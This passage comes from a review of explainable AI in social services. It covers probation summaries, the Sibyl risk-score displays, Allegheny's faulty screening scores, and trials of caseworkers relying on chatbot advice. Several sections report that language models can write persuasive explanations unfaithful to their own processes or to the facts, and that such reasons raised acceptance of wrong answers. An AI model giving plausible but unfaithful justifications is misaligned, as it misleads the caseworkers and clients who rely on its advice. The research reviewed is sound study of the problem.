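To find the seams, a design team first imagines what could go wrong. It then works out how each failure could arise at each stage, from collecting the training data to using the finished system, and decides which weak points to show users. Forty-three people who use AI tried this process in a co-design study. According to Ehsan and Riedl, it helped the participants identify a system's blind spots and gave them somewhere to start investigating.

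A probation summary might carry the warning, "This tool has not read the court papers or any earlier notes." The Canadian child welfare agency could warn its staff that the model reads one note at a time and often fails to recognise local abbreviations. Like the empty box on a paper form, these warnings show what kind of information is missing. Even without knowing what was in the court papers, the new officer would have a reason to open them.

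This is probably the most useful of the proposals for contextual gaps. It also takes fairly little work, because the designers need to know how they set up the tool, not why the model chose a particular word. But they can only warn about weaknesses they have found, and staff may stop reading a warning that appears on every summary. The process also lets the design team decide which weak points to hide, and a supplier might prefer to hide the ones that would put off a buyer.

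The third alternative is to test the model from the outside. Software breaks the user's question into easier ones and shows the model's answers to those too. A caseworker who asks whether a hostel accepts people with a conviction for arson might also see the model's answers about the hostel's address and phone number. If she knows these are wrong, she has reason to doubt the main answer. Ehsan and Riedl report that this approach has made people better at judging whether to trust an answer. It is suited to catching invented facts, such as the false contact details one peer specialist received, but would do little to reveal an unusual fact about a client.

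### Objections to leaving the box closed

Ehsan and Riedl's argument is more convincing for caseworkers than for developers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats studying a model's internals and explaining its individual outputs as complementary. Developers can study the internals to deal with problems such as bias and invented facts, while users need explanations to decide how far to trust an output and whether to contest it.

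A caseworker may benefit from research into models' internals that she could never use herself, such as the study of why models refuse to engage with suicidal disclosures. A service can also gain access to a model's internals by running an open model itself.

Judging explanations by their usefulness also has a drawback, because a false explanation can be useful, or at least seem so. Ehsan and Riedl accept explanations that other software produces without access to the model, as long as people can act on them. But *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) warns that language models can write convincing explanations that match neither their own processes nor the facts.

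In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant replies that he is travelling with a child and prefers the outdoors. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether these details affected the recommendation or whether the model put the reasons together afterwards. A caseworker would have the same difficulty if a tool justified a care plan by citing the family's wishes.

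*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) presents this as a dilemma. An explanation that is faithful to the model may mean nothing to the people who have to act on it, while one that resembles a human explanation may persuade them but have little to do with the model. The paper favours incomplete explanations that suit the user's situation, and argues that technically faithful ones can also give a false sense of understanding. Participants identifying fake reviews found highlighted words seemingly arbitrary and described the paper's written narratives as structured and coherent, though a misleading narrative could also have those qualities.

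Human-centred researchers take this risk seriously. Ehsan is a co-organiser of a 2026 workshop on misleading AI explanations at ACM IUI, a conference on user interfaces. Colleagues' notes and warnings about weak points largely avoid the dilemma, because they aren't explanations of how the model reached its answer. They can still be wrong or out of date, but a caseworker can check them, for example by finding out whether a bus still stops at the pantry.

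The newest AI systems include agents, which plan several steps and use other software to carry them out. An agent might search for a hostel, choose one and send the referral. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, by the organisers of a 2026 workshop, says that even their own expanded frameworks struggle with such systems. A caseworker would need to know why the agent chose that hostel, what it might do next and whether she could still stop it.

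### Sibyl: explaining a risk score to screeners

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the human-centred approach to child welfare. They worked for about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado. All of them acted as screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate.

The county was introducing a predictive risk score. A statistical model used 461 factors, including a child's age, past referrals and past court involvement, to estimate the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years. It converted this estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

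The researchers first watched the screeners work without the score. A team spent five to ten minutes on each report. It spent most of that time on the details of the case, and much of it weighing factors that suggested higher risk against factors that suggested lower risk. The team then discussed its decision for a minute or two.

Next, three teams each reviewed seven to nine real past cases, this time with the score. They tended to disregard the score when it conflicted with their judgement, and one team said they did not know enough about what it meant to use it accurately. But an unexplained score could still be useful. One team was surprised by a high score and looked at the family's history again.

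The researchers designed five displays to accompany the score and asked the screeners for feedback. They then tested four of them.

| Display | What the screener saw | Share of case analyses in which screeners called it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Factor contributions | How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% |
| Factor distributions | How often past children with a given score were removed from home, and what their factors looked like | 20.5% |
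| What-if tool | How the score would change if some factors were different | 16.4% |
| Factor importance | Which factors mattered most to the model overall | 0% |
| Similar past cases | The child welfare histories of children with similar factors | Not tested |

The researchers dropped the similar cases because screeners feared they would lead to bad decisions. The county discourages screeners from basing decisions on similar past cases, since this can produce bias or a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, if the county had removed one child from home, screeners might judge a similar child to be in more danger.

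Screeners also worried that people would misread the what-if tool. They had wanted to know what they could change to reduce a child's risk. But the model had learned associations, not causes, so a change that lowered the score would not necessarily make the child safer.

Thirteen screeners took part in the main test. Each was shown seven cases, but together they completed only 73 of the 91 possible analyses. Each case combined a real description from a past report, with the names changed, and artificial data for the factors. The screeners decided whether to investigate, rated their trust in the model and said which displays had helped.

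The display of factor contributions matched the way screeners already worked. The researchers had replaced the technical terms "positive" and "negative" with the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". But this display was also the default, so it may have been popular partly because busy screeners saw it first.

After the test, the researchers simplified the display. They showed only the ten factors with the largest contributions unless the user asked for more, and combined overlapping factors, such as a child's exact age and age group. They also replaced entries marked "false" with plain statements such as "child does not have siblings".

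### What affected the screeners' trust

The researchers also asked the screeners what made them trust the model more or less. Twelve answers gave reasons for trusting it less, and three of those cited an important factor missing from the model. One screener thought a report was a matter for the police, and another thought an open case might already have dealt with the problem. The screeners could notice such gaps because they had read the description of what happened, while the model used only its fixed list of factors.

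Among the 41 answers that gave reasons for greater trust, the most common reason was that the score agreed with the screener's own view. But if the model and the screener have both missed something, their agreement will make the screener more confident in the wrong decision.

The display also showed one screener that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered a child's score considerably. The screener could not imagine why this would be protective. Without the display, the screener would have seen only a lower score. The explanation helped the screener question how the model handled missing context, though it did not supply the parents' ages.

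Before the main test, the researchers tried the tool on 12 data and social scientists with no experience of screening. The scientists reported using the score "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One could not understand a case description, so they deferred completely to the model. People who know least about a case may rely on the model most, even when they have an explanation.

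Zytek and colleagues measured whether screeners found the displays helpful, not whether they made better decisions. Screeners could have liked the factor contributions and still made the same decisions as before, or worse ones. The researchers could not compare the decisions with what later happened to the children because the factors were artificial. The artificial factors may also have made the cases confusing, and one screener noticed discrepancies between the report and the tool's data.

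Sibyl also explained a linear model, which is much simpler than a language model. It calculated the contributions with a method based on Shapley values. In a linear model, these can reduce to

contribution = weight × (child's value − average value)

Suppose each past referral adds 0.02 to the estimated risk, the average child has five referrals and this child has two. The contribution is 0.02 × (2 − 5), or −0.06. The screen can show exactly how the model used the number of referrals.

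A language model that read the written report would have no such fixed weights. It could produce a display that looked like Sibyl's, with bars for risk and protective factors, but the bars might not reflect what produced its answer. The screeners' enthusiasm for factor contributions suggests they would welcome such a display, which makes its faithfulness more important.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on decisions

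Sibyl involved its intended users much more than most research on explainable AI does. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms suggesting that people had helped to evaluate a method. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested an explanation with people.

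The true share is probably higher, because the search terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "user test" but not the common phrase "user study". Judging by Sibyl's abstract, the search would have missed that paper. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations with people. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which a larger share, though still only one in five, had done so.

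Many of the tests in the reviewed papers were also weak. Some used students in place of the intended professional users, and others had only two or three experts. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Researchers often simply asked participants whether something was explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse explanation.

Newer reviews find similar problems. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles that did study users. It notes that most explanations are still static, and cites an earlier review in which questionnaires mainly measured qualities such as usefulness, satisfaction and trust. Mathur and Desai add that most evaluations show people an explanation once, under controlled conditions. But a caseworker may use the same tool every day for years, and her trust in it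 could change after one serious mistake.

Even in 2026, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* describes human-centred evaluations as "relatively limited" and says they rarely draw on cognitive or social science.

Language models now make it easier to produce explanations that people like. *Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to explain, in everyday language, another model's assessments of people's well-being. The language model's rankings of the important factors closely matched those from established technical methods, and the 56 participants found the explanations clear and easy to use. But the study relied on participants' ratings of their experience, so it can't show whether the explanations would help a doctor notice a wrong assessment.

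*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) draws on a study of 14 people in medicine and education to propose a more demanding test. Designers would state in advance what they expect users to do with an explanation, then measure whether users do it. For the pantry tool, designers might expect the caseworker to ask whether the client has a car. Researchers could then compare how often caseworkers ask, and how many clients get home with enough food, with and without the explanation.

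## Do explanations help people catch a language model's mistakes?

A caseworker who gets advice from a model can go wrong by accepting bad advice (over-reliance) or rejecting good advice (under-reliance).

| | She accepts the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | She catches the mistake |

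An explanation that makes people more willing to accept all of a model's advice will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. To help people catch mistakes, an explanation has to make them accept less of the wrong advice, preferably without making them reject more of the right advice.

Overall accuracy can hide a failure to catch mistakes. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a caseworker who always follows it will also be right 90% of the time but catch none of its mistakes. Researchers therefore need cases with known answers and some wrong advice. Such cases are hard to find in human services, so most of the experiments use quiz questions or old records.

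### Benefits caseworkers and a simulated chatbot

The trial closest to everyday practice took place in Los Angeles. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofits a 45-question test on California's version of SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, but they help clients with many programmes and can't be experts in all of them.

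Each question described a client and offered four or five possible answers. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government agencies often make in SNAP cases, and at least two specialists confirmed each correct answer.

A control group of 31 caseworkers had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. Language models had written the suggestions in advance, and the researchers chose whether a caseworker saw a right or a wrong one to simulate chatbots that were right between 53% and 100% of the time.

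| Chatbot | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| Right 53–73% of the time | 26 | 57% |
| Right 80–93% of the time | 17 | 73% |
| Right 96–100% of the time | 51 | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots helped on average, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers often didn't know the answer. To measure the effect of individual suggestions, the researchers looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. The control group got 38% of these questions right. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18.

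Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, cutting it by about two-thirds. The control group got at least 75% of these questions right, so many caseworkers apparently gave up an answer they would have reached on their own. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Caseworkers often rejected good advice on hard questions. The control group answered 22% of these questions correctly. Caseworkers with a chatbot that was always right reached 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying its answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau" and consider it the bigger problem as chatbots improve.

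The caseworkers had reason to be cautious, since nobody had told them that the chatbot was always right, and the same caution would have protected their clients from a worse chatbot. But they did not become more cautious when the chatbot was worse. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, with no significant difference between good and bad chatbots. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

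The researchers in this trial told the models to give a rationale with each answer, so the suggestions generally contained reasons, though some did little more than repeat the question and the answer. None quoted the policy itself. Every caseworker with a chatbot saw suggestions of this kind, and no group saw only the answers, so the trial can't show whether the reasons helped or harmed. The reasons were not enough, however, for caseworkers to tell good advice from bad.

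The study's conditions made mistakes harder to catch than they might be at work. For each question, the researchers picked the most plausible wrong suggestion they could find. They also asked caseworkers not to use a search engine or another chatbot, whereas at work a caseworker who doubted an answer could look up the rule if she had time.

In another respect the test was easier than real work, because the screen showed everything relevant about the client. The answers to four of the 45 questions depended on details about the client. For example, a client over 60 who receives certain federal benefits can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but a younger client who is not legally disabled can't. Caseworkers did worse on these questions, with or without a chatbot. In a real conversation, the caseworker might not yet have asked about the client's disability, so she wouldn't know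 that it mattered and the chatbot's answer wouldn't account for it.

### What happens when an answer comes with reasons

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers have to show people the same answer with and without one. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 adults in the United States, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies.

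Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An assistant called Theta supplied an answer to each. The researchers had prepared these answers using commercial chatbots, and made half of them wrong without telling the participants. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The explanations gave reasons to believe the answer, but did not necessarily describe how a model had reached it.

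| What came with the answer | People accepted it when right | People accepted it when wrong | People wanted to ask a follow-up question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 26% |

Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. The percentages would differ for other questions, so the comparison between the rows is more informative.

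Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. When there were no sources, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers the same, at 5.5 out of 7 on average, so they could not use the justifications to tell which answers were wrong.

The fall in follow-up questions is a particular concern in human services, where a missing fact often comes out when somebody asks one more question. The participants were questioning the assistant, not a client, but a caseworker who feels that the matter is settled may also ask her client fewer questions.

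These results also show why accuracy alone is a poor measure. Suppose an assistant were right 90% of the time, and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the rates in the table. Adding an explanation would raise the share of correct decisions from about 63% to 72%, because people would reject far fewer right answers. But they would catch 17% of the wrong answers, down from 22%, and a manager who looked only at the total would miss that decline. Whether the explanation helped overall would depend on the kind of mistakes, since a wrong opening time does much less harm than a missed threat.

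### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources had a better effect than explanations: people shown links were more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links that chatbots provide.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the assistant was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, while people who had links but ignored them got 24%. Some of this gap may exist because careful people are more likely to click. Adding an explanation to the sources brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 77%, almost the level for an answer with neither.

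People were also more sceptical when an explanation contradicted itself. In the Brazil example, the assistant answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83% when it was consistent.

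Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The researchers had not added the contradictions deliberately, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, seven in ten participants accepted the wrong answer.

A contradiction also appears only when the model has written two conflicting statements. The probation summary that called Mark a friend contained no contradiction because it omitted that he was a co-defendant.

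### Does a neutral tone help?

Explanations may mislead people because language models write too persuasively. If so, a developer could solve the problem by telling the model to be neutral. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people recruited online.

Participants read a short profile and judged either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a class. They all saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

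The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, whatever their tone. Participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Extremely persuasive explanations did not have this effect, possibly because people found them exaggerated. A neutral tone therefore doesn't obviously protect people from a model's mistakes, and they may even be most likely to agree with a prediction when the explanation is plain and reasonable.

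The researchers also analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. Explanations seemed to increase people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. This fits the lack of any gain in accuracy, but it is weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

The explanations had little to add because the model made its prediction from the profile, which participants could already see, and then justified it. Marusich and colleagues point out that an earlier meta-analysis similarly found that older kinds of explanation, such as lists of important factors, often did not improve decisions more than the prediction alone did.

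In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4 to comment on the predictions of a conventional statistical model. That model predicted either a person's income, with 76% accuracy, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, with 62% accuracy. GPT-4 described how each fact in the person's profile might have contributed to the prediction. For a defendant charged with a felony, it wrote that felonies "are associated with more severe criminal behavior".

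GPT-4 had no information about how the other model worked, so its comments were guesses about that model's reasons. The prompt also stated that the study aimed to increase people's trust in the advice. Participants' accuracy did not improve significantly, whether they saw the comments one at a time or all together.

Li and colleagues had more success when they showed fewer comments. They trained software on data about how earlier participants had reacted, then used it to choose which comments to show for each decision. People who saw these comments made significantly more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions than people who saw comments chosen in other ways.

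This shows that written reasons can help, but the software needed data on how people had reacted to the comments in similar cases. A crisis line or family service would find such data hard to collect, especially if it also wanted to know which past decisions had been right.

### Reasons for saying no

The experiments so far used questions with clear answers. Many decisions in human services instead require someone to judge whether an application or referral is good enough to go further. An experiment at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose, is closer to this kind of work.

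Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 real submissions to a competition on health equity. The researchers counted the 72 evaluators who had experience with the programme as experts. The other 156 were volunteers from the wider community. Evaluators worked without AI, with only a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the submission, or with the same recommendation and written reasons.

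Evaluators who had AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a submission. When GPT-4 recommended failing a submission on an objective, factual criterion, adding reasons made no significant difference overall. When the criterion was a matter of judgement, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts and non-experts reacted similarly.

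The researchers tracked evaluators' mouse movements and clicks. Evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to fail on an objective criterion were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with written reasons. Written reasons can help a sceptical reader challenge a recommendation, but this seems to work better for facts than for judgements.

The published accounts differ on whether the decisions improved. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that evaluators did better with either kind of AI help than without it. But according to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a 2026 revision concludes that only the bare recommendations improved decisions. In that revision, the reasons led evaluators to reject more submissions that an independent expert panel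 would have let through.

According to both accounts, the reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions compared with a recommendation alone. The accounts differ on whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, so a service should not rely on either answer.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which cites the revision, suggests that the cleanest design for screening is to withhold reasons. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one experiment, which judged decisions by whether they agreed with a panel about early-stage ideas. A panel can be wrong. Withholding reasons could also leave a rejected applicant with nothing to contest.

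Wrongful rejections deserve particular attention in human services because the service may never discover them. If a tool gives a persuasive reason for giving an application low priority, the applicant may give up without anyone learning that she qualified.

### When explanations do help

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reported a much more favourable result from an experiment that tested several kinds of help on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

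| What participants saw | Overall accuracy | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and the model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | Under 50%, but the highest of the four |

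The language model's explanations reduced under-reliance and helped people correct mistakes, but participants still failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions.

Another experiment from the same project seemed to point the other way, with people correcting 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it only stated how likely it was to be right. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts that the researchers first presented their work as evidence of a "Persuasion Paradox". Their August 2026 revision reports that the differences in how often people corrected mistakes were not statistically significant, and concludes that no single kind of support works for every task.

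Tasks differ in how easily people can check the explanation. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of an argument with the text. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had already made this case in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they might gain, rather than simply being gullible.

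Five studies tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI by asking 731 people to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a lot of effort, but if the explanation shows the proposed route, people can easily check whether it runs into a wall. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze, but helped less or not at all when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to use. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

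### The cost of checking

A simple formula captures the main idea. Let p be how likely a caseworker thinks it is that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L the loss she would avoid by finding it and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c

Suppose she thinks one in ten pantry recommendations is wrong, and that a wasted journey is as bad as losing an hour of her own time. If a check is certain to reveal any mistake, it is worth up to six minutes of her time (0.1 × 1 × 60).

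One way an explanation can affect this calculation is by changing what she checks. If it says "A has more food, assuming the client can drive there," she can ask the client about driving, which takes ten seconds and settles the matter. If it says only "A has more food," she will phone the pantry about its stock. The call might take four minutes, and she can't know beforehand that it won't reveal the actual problem, which is that the client has no car.

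A convincing explanation can also make her think the advice is less likely to be wrong. If it halves her estimate to one in twenty, a check will seem worth only three minutes of her time, and she will not make the four-minute call. Explanations therefore reduce over-reliance if they lower the effort of checking more than they lower its apparent value.

The effort needed to check an explanation may account for much of what Kim and colleagues found. People can check for a contradiction just by reading the paragraph, and checking a source takes a click and a minute or two of reading. When an explanation had no links, participants had nothing to check it against, because the researchers had asked them not to search the internet. The benefits caseworkers were in a similar position, with plausible reasons but no policy text. Neither experiment set out to test the effect of this effort, so this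 is an interpretation of their results.

Predictions about people's futures are even harder to check. A participant who reads that a defendant is likely to reoffend because of a felony charge can confirm the charge but not what the defendant will do over the next two years.

### Why missing facts are expensive to check

An explanation does little to reduce the work of checking when the missing fact lies outside the text. An officer who reads that a man is staying with a friend can compare the explanation with the transcript and find that it fits perfectly. To find out who the friend is, she would have to look somewhere else, and the explanation doesn't indicate where.

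She could read the court papers, go through the earlier notes, phone the previous officer or ask the man directly. Any of these might turn up something important, but usually they would turn up nothing. If there were 20 places to look and each took five minutes, a full check would take 100 minutes, probably longer than it would take her to write the summary herself. In the maze, the explanation made checking less work than doing the task, but a thorough check here includes most of the task.

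Any single check is also unlikely to find a mistake. Suppose the officer thinks that one summary in ten has a serious gap, and that the missing fact is equally likely to be in any of 20 places. Even if finding it would save ten hours of work later, checking one place would save an average of only three minutes (0.1 × 0.05 × 600). An officer who skips a five-minute check is not being careless, but skipping it across thousands of summaries will let some serious mistakes through.

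The previous officer, however, knows who Mark is, so she can check the explanation in the time it takes to read it.

But people may not appreciate how useful an explanation can be when they have information the AI lacks. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants made loan decisions with the help of an AI's predictions. In one experiment, an explanation complemented information that only the participants had and made their decisions more accurate. They still undervalued it, apparently because they did not think through how they would use it in different circumstances.

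Participants were more likely to overrule the AI's recommendation when explanations showed that it had penalised borrowers who were female or not white. But when their own bonuses depended on whether loans were repaid, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. A caseworker with a target for closing cases could be similarly tempted to avoid explanations that would complicate her decision, and she may never see them if they appear only when she clicks.

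### How far the results apply to caseworkers

The online participants had little at stake. Kim and colleagues paid their participants $3.75 for about 15 minutes of trivia, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Caseworkers are accountable for their decisions and care about their clients, so they have more reason to check the model's answers, but they also have less time and more cases.

The evidence suggests that professional experience gives only limited protection against a model's mistakes. In the benefits trial, accuracy was only weakly related to years of experience, and wrong suggestions misled caseworkers even on easy questions. About 37% of caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers in busy offices are distracted too. At MIT Solve, showing the model's reasons increased compliance with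 its suggestions as much among experts as among volunteers.

The child welfare screeners who tried Sibyl judged more independently than the benefits caseworkers, perhaps because the screeners could compare the risk score with a written report that the model had not used. The caseworkers had no separate information to compare with the suggestion, which covered the same facts as the question, and only 4% of them were very familiar with the material.

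Expertise probably helps people catch a model's mistakes most when it gives them facts or rules to compare with the model's answer. An experienced caseworker may therefore catch a mistake about a family she has known for years but miss one about an unfamiliar benefit.

None of the experiments described here directly tested whether explanations help caseworkers notice that a model is missing context. Such a test would give caseworkers the same advice with and without reasons, in cases where some of them knew a fact the model lacked. In most of the experiments, the person and the model had the same information, so the mistakes came from the model's reasoning or general knowledge. The results probably overstate how well explanations help people find missing context, because participants were given the relevant facts about each case.

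### People who use a chatbot alone

These experiments also did not involve people in distress, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results with them. Someone who asks a chatbot about her own situation knows facts that a caseworker might not. If she can't drive and the chatbot recommends a distant food pantry, explaining that she can drive there, she will see the mistake immediately.

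She is less likely to notice a mistake about the rules. Kim's participants, who were calm and had time to think, rated explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones. A person who is frightened, exhausted or about to lose her home may find even a simple check difficult. She has good reason to check, but she may not know which office to call, or may have no credit on her phone.

The fall in follow-up questions could matter most when a person uses a chatbot alone, because she may close it and act on its answer. A caseworker who accepts an answer that sounds complete may still learn the missing fact later in the conversation.

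Gosciak and colleagues chose to study caseworkers instead of clients partly because trained staff can stop wrong answers from reaching the people they help. In their trial, the caseworkers often failed to catch wrong answers, even on questions that most of their colleagues could answer on their own. A client who uses the chatbot directly has no caseworker to catch any of its mistakes.

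## Can workers supply the missing context without an explanation?

Organisations often defend an imperfect tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This assumes that workers will notice what the tool has missed and supply it from their own knowledge. The longest record for testing that assumption comes from child welfare in the United States, where some screeners have used predictive risk scores since 2016.

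A risk score always draws on the same database entries and produces only a number, such as 14, which nobody could use as a substitute for a family's history. A language model's inputs can vary, and it produces prose that a busy worker can read in place of the case notes.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child welfare hotline. The tool used county records to estimate the chance that someone would report a child again and the chance that the county would remove the child from home. It converted these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest one for the family. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and a screener who didn't want to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. The screen didn't show the reasons for the score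 or the data behind it.

Some of the scores were wrong because the database queries that fed the tool sometimes returned zeros in place of the real entries. A family with a long history could therefore look as if it had little or none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a test by recalculating what each score should have been and comparing it with the score on the screen.

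Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose scores were too low, such as a 12 that should have been a 17, and about 30% of the others. Screeners who simply followed the displayed score would have investigated both groups equally often. The county then provided services to more than half of the under-scored families it investigated, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated, so the extra investigations seem to have been justified.

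The fault had removed facts from the model's input, but the family's history was still correct in the county's records, which the screeners could open. They also knew what the caller had reported, so they did not have to realise that a score was wrong. This is probably the easiest kind of contextual gap for a worker to fill, because the missing fact is in a system she already uses.

In a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova could partly predict the errors from other information about the case, so the errors were not random. The under-scored families may therefore have differed from other families in ways that would have worried screeners anyway. Some recalculated scores also reflected later changes to the record, such as a new entry for the suspected perpetrator. If investigations produced some of those changes, the screeners would look more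 perceptive than they were, though the researchers think these changes had little effect on the scores.

This later analysis covers 10,946 calls. The fault kept the mandatory flag off 1,958 calls, more than two-thirds of those that should have had it. Screeners investigated these unflagged calls about as often as the calls that did show the flag. However, most of the unflagged calls still showed fairly high scores on the screen, so screeners had some indication of the danger from the tool.

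The evidence that screeners caught false alarms is weaker. In the first analysis, they investigated 57% of the cases with a mistaken flag, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, so they may have rejected some of the mistaken flags. But the later analysis found signs that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely, and that these investigations led to services less often. Only 41 calls had a mistaken flag, too few for a firm conclusion. The need for a supervisor's approval could also explain the pattern, even if screeners did not trust the score.

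De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test whether an explanation would have helped. They think a display of the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, for example by showing "previous reports: 0" for a family the screener remembered. Or screeners might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. The display would then have repeated the error and made screeners less likely to find it.

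### Disagreement and racial gaps

The context workers supply may include prejudice as well as knowledge. In some American courts, judges have overruled risk scores in ways that widened racial gaps. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether Allegheny's screeners did the same. It compared their decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a correct score of 15 or more and nobody else.

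| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| The tool alone, 2016–18 (imaginary) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Screeners with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Screeners decided against investigating 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children even though the tool's score favoured investigation. They investigated another 13.1% of Black children and, judging by the study's totals, about 19.5% of white children when the score did not favour it. Together, these decisions cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children to less than half of what the tool alone would have produced.

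To find out why, the researchers watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors at the hotline in 2021. A common complaint was that the score did not properly reflect the new allegation. One caseworker said this would be true even if the report read "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". In one case, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's mental health medication. The tool rated the risk as low, but the caseworker planned to override it because the allegation was serious and resembled an earlier report.

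Workers also thought the score was too high for families who used public services and too low for those who didn't. County records don't show therapy that a family pays for privately. One family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times and scored 20, but the caseworker saw no use in an investigation because the child was already in custody. Black families are more likely to appear in these records, so a screener who adjusted for families' use of public services would narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race. Some caseworkers also deliberately adjusted for racial bias among the people who make reports.

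These reasons are plausible, but the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the table, and the county had changed the tool by then. The researchers also showed the workers figures on the racial gap before asking about it. Like a model's self-explanations, people's accounts of their own decisions may leave out what influenced those decisions.

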